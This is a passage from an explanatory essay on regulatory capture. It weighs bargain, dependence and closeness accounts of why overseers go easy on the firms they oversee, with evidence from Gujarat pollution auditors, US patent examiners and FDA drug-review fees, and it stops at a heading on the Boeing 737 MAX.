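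The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* rejects Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whichever group is willing to pay most. A group has more power when it wants the inefficient regulation that results when the principal, such as a ministry, is poorly informed. An official who can only hide evidence has something to offer a firm that benefits from the ministry's ignorance, but much less to offer a group that wants the facts known.

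An inspector's silence is worth less if outsiders, such as a residents' association, may produce the same evidence the next week. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a companion paper on regulatory institutions, considers public hearings at which watchdog groups can challenge a proposed rule.

### Deals that no court will enforce

Most of these models assume that the firm and the official can make a binding agreement, but no court would enforce one. An inspector could accept a holiday paid for by the plant and then report the plant anyway.

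Repeated dealings can enforce a bargain in place of a court, because each side keeps its word to protect future gains. In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) modelled capture as the result of repeated interaction between an interest group and an agency. The outcome depends on how much the ministry, the regulator and the firm each value the future, and on what each knows. De Chiara and Schwarz describe the paper's aim as explaining why regulation becomes less efficient over time. In the model, collusion becomes easier as dealings accumulate, which provides a mechanism for the ageing of Bernstein's commission. The model also explains why secret deals lose some of their value in the exchange, which earlier models had assumed.

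The conditions under which a repeated deal will last can be calculated. Each year the plant gives the inspector a favour worth *b*, and he keeps quiet. In any year he could take the favour, report the plant anyway and gain an extra *g*, perhaps through a promotion, but the plant would give him nothing after that. He values next year's favours at a fraction *δ* of this year's, and each year there is a probability *ρ* that his superiors will move him to a different plant, which ends the deal.

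A favour due next year is therefore worth *δ*(1 − *ρ*)*b* to him now, one due in two years is worth *δ*²(1 − *ρ*)²*b*, and so on. The whole series adds up to *b* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *ρ*)). Breaking the deal gives him *b* + *g*. He keeps his word if

*b* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *ρ*)) ≥ *b* + *g*

which is the same as

*δ*(1 − *ρ*) ≥ *g* / (*b* + *g*)

If the yearly favour is worth 1, the gain from betrayal is 4, and *δ* = 0.95, betrayal is worth 5 in total, and the deal lasts only if *δ*(1 − *ρ*) is at least 0.8.

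| Chance of a move each year | Value of keeping the deal | Does the deal hold? | Smallest yearly favour that would sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | Yes | 0.68 |
| 0.15 | 5.2 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 4.2 | No | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | No | 4.42 |

Without rotation, the deal holds easily. It fails once *ρ*, the annual chance of a move, exceeds about 0.16, or an average of one move about every six years. But the plant can restore the deal by offering a larger favour. At a 20 per cent annual chance of a move, raising the favour from 1 to 1.26 is enough, so a profitable plant could easily offset a modest rotation policy.

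Rotation also lowers the bonus needed to get inspectors to report. If inspectors never move, one will break the deal only if the gain from reporting exceeds 19. With a 10 per cent chance of a move each year, the gain need only exceed 5.9. So a rotation policy too weak to end collusion by itself could still be worth combining with a reward for reporting.

The formula assumes that inspectors move at random times. If everyone knows that the inspector will leave in exactly five years, standard game theory implies that the deal fails from the start. In the fifth year he has no future favours to protect, so he would report the plant, and the plant, expecting this, pays him nothing. He then has nothing to protect in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. But people seldom reason this far ahead, and a favour that arrives after he leaves would give him something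 to protect in his last year.

Trust could make an old deal stronger than a new one, although nothing in the formula does. Suppose a new inspector thinks there is an 80 per cent chance each year that the plant will go on paying. Even if he is never moved, his doubt has the same effect as a 20 per cent chance each year of being moved, and the deal fails. After some years of small, reliable favours he may raise his estimate to 90 per cent, and then the deal holds.

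### Payment without bribes

Critics of these models point out that hardly anyone observes the payments. *A Theory of Soft Capture* calls the empirical support for bribery and revolving doors (officials moving into jobs with firms they regulated) "scarce and inconclusive". Bribes are secret, so we should not expect to see many of them, but secrecy alone is a weak defence of the models because the same defence could be made for a false theory.

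Payment often takes a legal form. Stigler suspected that so many politicians were lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a congressman's law firm was a convenient place to send money, whereas a doctor in Congress would have had to be bribed. For inspectors, the obvious equivalent is a well-paid job at the plant they inspect.

De Chiara and Schwarz show why a firm might prefer to reward inspectors with jobs even when it could bribe them. Unlike a bribe, which has to stay hidden, a job is public, so each new inspector can see what became of the last one and draw his own conclusion without anyone discussing it with him. Whistleblower protection does little against an unspoken understanding, and the firm can always tell a court that it hired the inspector for his expertise.

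Public hiring also weakens the case for rotation. Suppose the plant sees a different inspector every year, so that no personal deal could survive. Each year it needs one favour worth *v*, and afterwards it can reward the inspector with a job that costs it *w* above what his work is worth. If it breaks its promise, it saves *w* now, but no later inspector will trust it, so it loses *v* − *w* in every following year. That loss is worth *δ*(*v* − *w*) / (1 − *δ*), and the plant keeps its promise if

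*w* ≤ *δv*

The chance of moving an inspector does not appear in this condition. With *δ* = 0.95 and a favour worth 10, the plant can credibly promise up to 9.5, more than twice the 4 that an inspector gives up by staying silent. If the plant needs such a favour only once in ten years, the limit falls to about 6, which is still enough. If it will only ever need one favour, it cannot credibly promise anything. De Chiara and Schwarz likewise find that governments can safely leave the revolving door open when dealings are one-off or the firm is impatient.

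A government could ban inspectors from ever joining the firms they inspected, but this could deter people who accept low public salaries because they expect better jobs later, and firms could lose the benefit of what former regulators know. De Chiara and Schwarz therefore favour a conditional ban, which applies only to officials who failed to produce evidence against the firm. This ban also penalises honest inspectors of safe plants, who had no evidence to find. It can also tempt a firm to spend less on safety, because inspectors who find evidence at a dangerous plant are then free to join the firm. Some studies of actual careers find that officials who later join industry enforce the rules more strictly, which is a reason not to treat every such move as payment.

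Officials can also be rewarded less visibly, with an easy life. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses the economist Clare Leaver's idea that officials who care about their careers may distort decisions to avoid public criticism. If an inspector refuses a plant a permit, the plant will complain to the minister and the newspapers, but if he wrongly approves one, the neighbours may not find out for years. He can therefore avoid most complaints by approving permits whenever he is in doubt.

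*A Theory of Soft Capture* describes another version of the bargain. Collecting information takes a regulator time and money, and the firm supplies its own findings. The regulator saves himself the work and passes on an account that favours the firm.

Both of these probably stretch the idea of a bargain too far. If any comfort an inspector enjoys after approving a request counts as a reward, the theory fits every approval and, like the loosest version of the dependence view, rules nothing out. A reasonable test is whether the plant gives something for leniency that it would otherwise withhold. A job reserved for friendly inspectors meets this test, but a technical report sent to every inspector does not. An inspector who relies on that report because he cannot check it himself looks more like a case of dependence.

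### Where the two accounts part

Unlike a bargain, dependence can develop without any benefit to the overseer. It is also a problem with the institution rather than a personal deal between individuals, so it remains when they leave. An inspectorate that has no laboratory and has lost its testing skills has the same problem when the next inspector arrives.

These differences affect what is likely to change an inspectorate's decisions. A deal based on future jobs lies between the other two cases because it belongs to the plant's owner and can outlast any number of inspectors.

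| Change | Personal deal | Deal based on future jobs | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new inspector takes over | More refusals | Little change | Little change, or fewer refusals |
| The ministry bars lenient inspectors from jobs at the plant | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
| The inspectorate opens its own laboratory | Little change | Little change | More refusals |
| The plant gets a new owner but keeps its engineers and systems | More refusals for a time | More refusals for a time | Little change |

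For the first row, a new inspector's decisions are more informative than a departing one's. A departing inspector might become strict under either account, because he no longer has favours to protect or needs the engineers to answer his questions. A new inspector has no deal yet, so if he refuses requests that his predecessor would have approved, it becomes more likely that his predecessor had a personal deal. If he approves as many or more, he may be relying on the engineers even more heavily than his predecessor did, or he may have seen the job his predecessor moved to and want a similar one.

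A ban on jobs and a new laboratory can distinguish between those last two explanations better than rotation can, if they are introduced at different times. Governments tend to respond to a scandal by doing everything at once, which may be good policy but makes it hard to tell afterwards which explanation was right.

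## The case for closeness between overseer and overseen

Some scholars think that both of these accounts lead observers to call agencies captured on thin evidence. They also think that an inspector who works alongside a plant's engineers usually does a better job than one who keeps away from them.

### An easy accusation

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that students of regulation mistake a plausible story for a proven one. If a man is murdered days after a bitter argument with his son, detectives will want to question the son, but the argument alone will not convict him. Similarly, when regulators socialise with oil executives and then overlook the risk of a spill, the socialising is grounds for suspicion but does not by itself prove capture.

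In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. The letter inspired Bernstein's work on ageing commissions. It contains no direct evidence that the prediction came true, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as proof of capture.

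Stigler told researchers to deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects, by asking who gained. The economist Roger Noll warned that this risked circular reasoning, because every regulation shifts income and a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss agree, and criticise a 1992 argument by the economist Kip Viscusi about American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and Viscusi presumed they liked that the cost of compliance kept out newcomers. Inertia, public support for the limits or the difficulty of changing any American rule would explain their silence just as well.

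### Three things to prove

For Carpenter and Moss, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- State what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to show that the statement is wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
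- Show that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and meant to, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In the plant's case, a researcher would have to defend a particular pressure limit as the right one, show that the inspectorate had begun to approve higher pressures, and find evidence that the owner had sought this change. Hardly any accusation meets that standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of an agency that kept out new airlines, probably comes closest in the United States, but even there they find action and intent hard to prove.

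They leave open how to define the public interest. An essay in ProMarket suggests the more workable benchmark of whether an agency's decisions follow the legislature's intent, which courts already have procedures for assessing.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose the inspectorate costs £3 million a year and, when it works properly, prevents £10 million of harm, a net benefit of £7 million. If the owner's influence halves the harm prevented to £5 million, the public still gains £2 million, and the capture is weak. If the harm prevented falls to £2 million, the capture is strong, because the public loses £1 million a year and would be better off with no inspectorate or a completely new one. The labels depend on the damage, so an inspectorate that cared only about the owner would still be weakly captured if the public came out ahead.

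Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be common, and they object to critics who treat any sign of it as a reason for deregulation. Abolishing regulation is an especially odd remedy for what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened, because a firm that wants lax inspections is unlikely to object to having none.

### Does capture require intent?

Much of what the dependence view calls capture would fail the third test. When the inspectorate dropped its own pressure tests to save two salaries, nobody at the plant planned the result. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to regulators who gradually come to think like the firms they regulate. They call this capture only if firms deliberately fostered that outlook for their own benefit and the public suffered. They accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently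 far more common.

The intent test seems right for assigning blame, since it would be unfair to accuse the owner of capturing an inspectorate that weakened itself. But a bad approval endangers the plant's neighbours equally whether or not anyone intended it, and a ministry that waited for proof of intent could leave them in danger for years. The test may even miss some bargains, such as the unspoken understandings about future jobs that De Chiara and Schwarz describe.

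The test is therefore too narrow as a definition of capture. But it requires evidence of a cause, and the dependence view needs that too. Someone who drops the intent requirement should replace it with something equally strict, such as the comparison between teams that rely on the plant and teams that do not.

### The nursing home inspectors

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of Australian nursing home inspectors, suggests that capture takes more than one form. It examined inspectors' attitudes, their past careers in the industry, their hopes of joining it, and how toughly they enforced the standards. It found three separate attitudes: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems particular homes had in meeting standards, and an absence of toughness. An inspector might feel sorry for a home that cannot recruit nurses and still believe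 in strict enforcement.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Identification with the industry and sympathy for it were linked to hopes of a future job there, not to a past one. But neither the attitudes nor the career links explained much about how tough the inspectors' enforcement was. This is a problem for the bargain view, which implies that inspectors who hope for an industry job should go easy on the homes. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* concludes that capture arises from particular situations rather than a lasting trait of the inspector, and calls restrictions on moves between agency and industry a flawed policy.

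The results count less against the dependence view, because comparing inspectors can only reveal the effects of differences between them. If every inspector had relied on the homes' own records, all of them might have missed the same faults. A strict inspector is also not necessarily an accurate one, and can penalise the wrong home.

The finding that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency even fits a slow decline. Suppose that each year a fifth of the strict inspectors and a tenth of the lenient ones leave, and that recruits are evenly split between the two. Eventually only a third of the staff will be strict, even though no one has taken a payment or changed their mind.

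### What distance costs

An overseer that keeps its distance may know too little to be useful. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations subject to nursing home regulation and examined their compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that executives comply when they expect inspectors to detect violations, but none for the idea that more likely or more severe penalties improve compliance. Inspectors who know how a home really runs may therefore improve compliance more than larger fines would. But these regulators had only a narrow range of penalties, so the result may not hold for regulators with stronger powers, such as the power to shut down a reactor.

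In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite describe another drawback, using figures from the political scientist John Scholz. An agency wants a firm to remove sulphur from its emissions. The agency can be strict, or it can be flexible and overlook technical breaches. The firm can cooperate by finding better ways to cut pollution, or it can evade its obligations.

| Agency | Firm | Sulphur removed | Cost to the firm |
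|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Cooperates | 100 tons | $2 million |
| Flexible | Evades | 50 tons | $1 million |
| Strict | Cooperates | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Strict | Evades | 75 tons | $3 million |

The firm and the agency both do better when the agency is flexible and the firm cooperates than when the agency is strict and the firm evades. But each is tempted to exploit the other. The firm can save $1 million by evading, and the agency can remove another 25 tons by insisting on expensive equipment after the firm has cooperated. If they dealt with each other only once, each would exploit the other.

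When an agency and a firm deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the firm's last move. For example, a firm might gain $1 million in the year it starts evading but lose $1 million in every later year because the agency turns strict. Cooperating is worthwhile for that firm if it values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today, after allowing for the chance that the two sides won't meet again.

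Secret deals also depend on repeated encounters. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of 96 Australian agencies by Grabosky and Braithwaite, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies or a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, or if many inspectors came from the industry. We would expect these results whether closeness led to cooperation or to capture.

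### How much sympathy is too much

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a little capture can do good. In their model, a captured regulator cares about the firm's costs as well as the public's gains. They call capture efficient when it moves the regulator and the firm from mutual distrust to cooperation. It is inefficient when a firm that used to cooperate starts to evade and the regulator lets it. If the two already distrusted each other and the regulator stops responding to evasion, the capture is "zero-sum", because the firm gains at the public's expense. Efficient capture still serves the agency's mandate, since in Scholz's example it raises the sulphur removed from 75 tons to 100.

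The right amount of sympathy may be hard to find. Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public, and that insisting on extra equipment from a cooperative firm and getting strict with an evasive one each remove 25 more tons and cost the firm $2 million. A regulator who considers each year by itself and counts a dollar of the firm's costs as more than 50 cents will stop insisting on the extra equipment, which is good, but will also stop getting strict with the evasive firm. If evasion were more harmful, so that the evasive firm removed only 25 tons, a regulator who counted the firm's dollar as anything between 50 cents and a dollar would get both decisions right.

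Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation turns tit for tat into a practical policy. The regulator has a pyramid of responses, with cheap and gentle ones at the bottom. For the plant, these might be advice, then warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of its licence. The inspectorate starts with advice, moves up if the plant doesn't respond, and comes back down when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that regulators with severe penalties available will seldom need them.

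This works only if regulators move up the pyramid. An article in HelloCare (2019), an Australian website about aged care, quotes Kenneth Hayne, who led an official inquiry into financial misconduct. He found that one of Australia's financial regulators had rarely gone to court and another never had. The article blames the design of responsive regulation. Defenders of that design could reply that the regulators had ignored half of it, but Ayres and Braithwaite themselves suggest that regulators often cooperate because they want a working life without conflict. Closeness could well strengthen that wish.

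A regulator playing tit for tat also has to know what the firm did last time. Inspectors who cannot interpret the gauges will sometimes mistake evasion for cooperation and reward it, so they need some technical expertise of their own before closeness to the firm can help them.

### Bringing in a third party

In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. He and Ayres propose tripartism, in which a public interest group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The group could be an environmental charity or a trade union. At a unionised plant, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report, and could go to court if the inspector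 ignored a breach.

Third parties make capture more expensive. Suppose a lenient inspectorate is worth 10 to the owner, and winning over any one body costs 4. If the owner only has to win over the inspectorate, he gains 6. If he must also win over two outside groups, he spends 12 in total and loses 2. Some campaigners also can't be won over at all.

The owner might capture the groups too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rivals to be able to replace them. Groups can also have influence without taking a seat. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, describes a federation of Australian consumer organisations that could send representatives to only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. The federation sometimes declined an invitation to join one but asked for the drafts and minutes, which signalled that it might still step in.

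*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that these proposals give too little weight to the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. The safety representative, for example, depends on the plant for his wages. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that most such representatives would take enforcement action against their employer, and think groups would probably need salaried lawyers.

A third party also cannot correct an error it shares with the regulator. If the engineers understate a pressure increase, a residents' group with full access to the inspectorate's files will read the same false figure. Tripartism therefore strengthens an overseer's willingness to refuse more than it improves the overseer's knowledge, unless the group has its own experts. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest the state could pay for them.

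They call their case for tripartism purely theoretical, and the evidence from Australian nursing homes does not settle whether it is right. *Politics of Legalism* (1995) found regulation there less formal than in the United States, possibly because government, industry and advocacy groups trusted one another more. In 2023 David Tune, a former senior official, completed the government-commissioned *Independent Capability Review of the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*, which examined the national regulator. Crikey, an Australian news site, reports that people who complained to the regulator could not review what care providers had submitted, and that some of those consulted believed the regulator sided with providers. Their belief doesn't prove capture, but they had little chance of testing it without access to that material.

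### Skill from the industry

The case for closeness also supports hiring inspectors from industry and keeping them in the same posting for years. A former control engineer can interpret the plant's readings on her first day, and after five years she knows which valve sticks in cold weather. Moving her to another posting would waste some of that knowledge. Ayres and Braithwaite add that the professional contacts of recruits from industry may help cooperation develop. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, critics of such hiring have relied largely on anecdotes, though researchers are now collecting data, including data on patent examiners' decisions.

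A defender of the dependence view can reply that skill borrowed from the plant is itself a dependence. This is true of an engineer on loan, because the plant can recall her after an unwelcome refusal, but less true of one who has resigned from the plant and joined the inspectorate for good. If she raises the share of checks that inspectors can do alone from four in ten to eight in ten, they need the plant less.

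But her knowledge will become outdated. When the plant installs a new control system, she may have to ask her former colleagues how it works, and the eight checks may fall to five. When she retires, the inspectorate will have to recruit from the plant again unless other plants or universities train people with the same skills.

Skill gained during a long posting is harder to judge, because an inspector who learned to read the gauges from the plant's engineers may also have learned from them which alarms to ignore. Having a second team check her approvals could show whether she did.

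### Where the three accounts disagree

A low number of refusals is compatible with all three accounts. They differ on what happens to requests that someone independent of the overseen party would judge faulty.

| Question | Dependence view | Bargain view | Closeness view |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an overseer relies more on the overseen party but gets no new reward, does it stop fewer faulty requests? | Yes | No change | No, it stops more because it knows more |
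| Do overseers who hope to work for the overseen party approve more faulty requests? | Not for that reason | Yes | No |
| Does rotation lead overseers to stop more faulty requests? | No, and perhaps fewer | Yes, if the deals are personal | No, because newcomers know less |
| Does monitoring the overseers lead them to stop more faulty requests? | Only if it gives them information or support from elsewhere | Yes, if it exposes deals or makes them costlier | Yes, if it preserves cooperation |
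| Does an independent source of data or skill lead them to stop more faulty requests? | Yes | Little change | Only if it adds to what they learn from the overseen party |

The first question best separates the accounts, because each implies a different answer. It is also hard to test, since an overseer that starts to rely on a firm for information may start receiving other things from it at the same time.

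## Does dependence change what overseers decide?

To find out whether dependence changes decisions, a researcher has to know what the right decision would have been and compare overseers who differ in how much they rely on the overseen party but in little else. Economists in India came close to this for dependence on payment. The comparisons are rougher for dependence through careers and budgets, and the best-known case of delegated technical work comes from investigations into two air crashes.

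### Payment: pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, decided that government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

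The rules included some safeguards against the obvious conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

But factories under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Most of the factories in the paper's sample made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up,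 but lost.

With the board's cooperation, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
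- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported dust from boiler chimneys as within the legal limit at 93 per cent of these factories, and as only just within it at 73 per cent. The colleges' repeat readings put 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent just within it. If the auditors' readings had bunched just below the limit because factories cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, the repeat readings would have bunched there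 too.

The same comparison for all the pollutants together gives these rounded figures:

| Out of every 100 readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the repeat check | 56 | 62 |
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85 | 67 |
| Over the limit, but reported as within it | 29 | 5 |

Auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations (29 out of 44) under the old system and about one in seven under the new one.

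Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the factory came under the new system. Testing the dependence view requires a comparison between teams, and this is close to one, because a firm that didn't know how to measure pollution, or that sympathised with industry in general, would have misreported under both systems.

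Factories responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old one. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

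The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the board. When the board found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's utilities. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent. More honest auditing would have made less difference if the board had never punished anyone.

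The experiment cannot show that the change in who paid the auditors caused all this. The economists had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor paid from the central fund would want a reputation for leniency. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the larger fee and also take extra money from the factory.

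Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that the bonuses and the checking were part of the explanation, alongside payment. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old system if one of their clients had recently had a surprise check, though Duflo and colleagues call this second result tentative. The experiment does rule out that auditors became more honest simply because they were richer, since firms that worked under both systems had the same bank balance whichever factory they were auditing.

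The board later adopted some of the changes. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported this one, the revised audit scheme dates from January 2015 and cites the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules include random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. Two years of results cannot show whether such rules will keep working, and Duflo and colleagues note that those doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

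### Careers: patent examiners and their next employers

The US Patent and Trademark Office employs thousands of examiners to decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many leave after a few years to join law firms that prepare patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000.

Patent examiners have wide discretion to do favours. Nearly any application can end in a patent if the applicant agrees to narrow its claims, the statements that define what nobody else may make or use. A strict examiner can insist on very narrow claims until the applicant gives up. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but seldom have time to look at them closely. The examiner and the law firm know each other's identity because both names appear at the top of the letters the firm receives.

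In the working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms those examiners later joined. Examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent.

That gap could also arise because examiners who leave are generous to everyone, or because the firms that hire them submit better applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann account for both possibilities by comparing how the same examiner treats different firms and how different examiners treat the same firm. Suppose that examiner A, who later joins firm X, grants 80 per cent of X's applications and 65 per cent of Y's. Examiner B, who joins neither firm, grants 70 per cent of X's and 65 per cent of Y's. B's decisions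 suggest that better applications raise X's grant rate by 5 points relative to Y's. A's grant rate is 15 points higher for X than for Y, which leaves 10 points that neither A's general generosity nor the quality of X's applications explains.

A could still have innocent reasons for favouring X. He might know its technology unusually well and recognise merit that B misses, and X might have hired him for that knowledge. He might have received a run of good applications from X by chance and decided it would be a good place to work. Or he might have picked X's easiest cases for himself, though this is unlikely because the office allocates applications within each specialist unit roughly at random.

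Later patents cite the patents that examiners granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often. This is the best evidence that skill does not explain the extra grants. If examiners had recognised merit that others missed, those patents should be at least as good as the others they granted. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the drop is what one would expect if examiners had applied a lower standard to future employers. These examiners were not poor judges in general, since patents granted by examiners who later left received roughly 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents.

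Two other comparisons bear on why examiners were lenient. Examiners were also lenient with firms that never hired them but had offices near the firm that did. Their grant rate for firms in the same postal district was 4 to 7.5 percentage points higher, as we would expect if they wanted to please every firm where they might apply for a job. Examiners were also more lenient towards future employers when the job market was strong, by an average of 16 percentage points in years when private employment grew strongly, compared with 7.4 points in weak years.

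The third comparison uses where examiners went to university, which was settled before they joined the patent office. People often look for work near where they studied, and examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern, which suggests that the extra grants were not just loyalty to the area.

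Examiners also granted broader patents to clients of the law firms that later hired them. On average, examination adds about 65 words to an applicant's shortest independent claim, and the extra words usually narrow it. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, examination added about 12 to 14 fewer words. Errors in the claims data make this result less reliable than the others.

The patent study and the Australian research on nursing homes measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Makkai and Braithwaite found that nursing home inspectors' hopes of an industry job explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules. But they compared inspectors with one another, and an inspector who was strict with most homes but easy on one possible employer might have looked no different from her colleagues. The patent data can show leniency toward a single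 possible employer. Patent examiners also decide largely alone, whereas several people may see what goes on in a nursing home.

Results from other agencies differ too. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. The research showed that law firms defending companies against the commission hired its harsher prosecutors. A prosecutor may impress a future employer by winning cases, whereas a patent examiner can please one by granting a patent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues that whether such job moves are desirable can depend on the agency.

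An examiner may simply avoid annoying people he will soon ask for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made an explicit deal, or conclude that governments should ban examiners from taking these jobs. A ban could deter recruits and remove an incentive, because the hope of leaving for a better-paid job may make examiners work harder.

### Budget: drug companies' fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States, has collected fees from drug companies under a 1992 law. It gained the power to charge them in exchange for agreeing to quick decisions, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. The share has grown since then, and in the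 early 2020s the FDA put the industry's contribution to all its work on human drugs at about 65 per cent.

A company cannot punish the FDA for a refusal by withholding its fee, because the law sets the fee and the company has to pay it to get a decision. The agency is exposed when the fees come up for renewal, which Congress has to approve every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry. The current authority expires at the end of September 2027, and the FDA's recommendations for the next five years are due in Congress by mid-January of that year. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would have to find another way to pay many of its reviewers.

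The FDA's main target is for review speed, and in 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress...*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law makes the agency meet the deadlines, but Congress has tied renewal of the fees to them.

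*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems than others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, which Carpenter corrected and supplemented with newer data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the revised figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later received the FDA's most serious label warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 other drugs.

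That is about 13 of the 88 drugs, compared with the 4 or 5 expected at the rate for the others. The difference is only about 8 or 9 drugs, so a few disputed classifications could change the result quite a lot.

These figures are better evidence about the effect of deadlines than about the effect of fees. The FDA was collecting fees throughout the period, so fees cannot by themselves explain why some approvals turned out worse than others. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might have rushed in the same way. Reviewers can also meet the targets by rejecting an application. If they were too willing to please the companies, we would expect more bad approvals whether or not a deadline was near. A cluster just before the deadline suggests that they ran out of time to find or weigh the evidence.

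The fees may still matter indirectly, because they give the deadline its force. A reviewer who misses it puts at risk a target that partly determines the agency's income for the next five years. The 2008 study could not measure that pressure, because it had no comparison group of reviewers who worked to the same deadlines but whose agency's income did not depend on meeting them.

The pattern may also have an innocent explanation. Drugs that are hard to assess take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often, and they may also be more likely to cause trouble afterwards. In a larger follow-up, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out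 obvious alternative explanations and that the data contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had a reason to defend it, but the agency had been right about mistakes in the earlier data. The link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible but disputed, and nobody in this debate has shown that fees make the FDA more lenient.

### Delegated technical work: the Boeing 737 MAX

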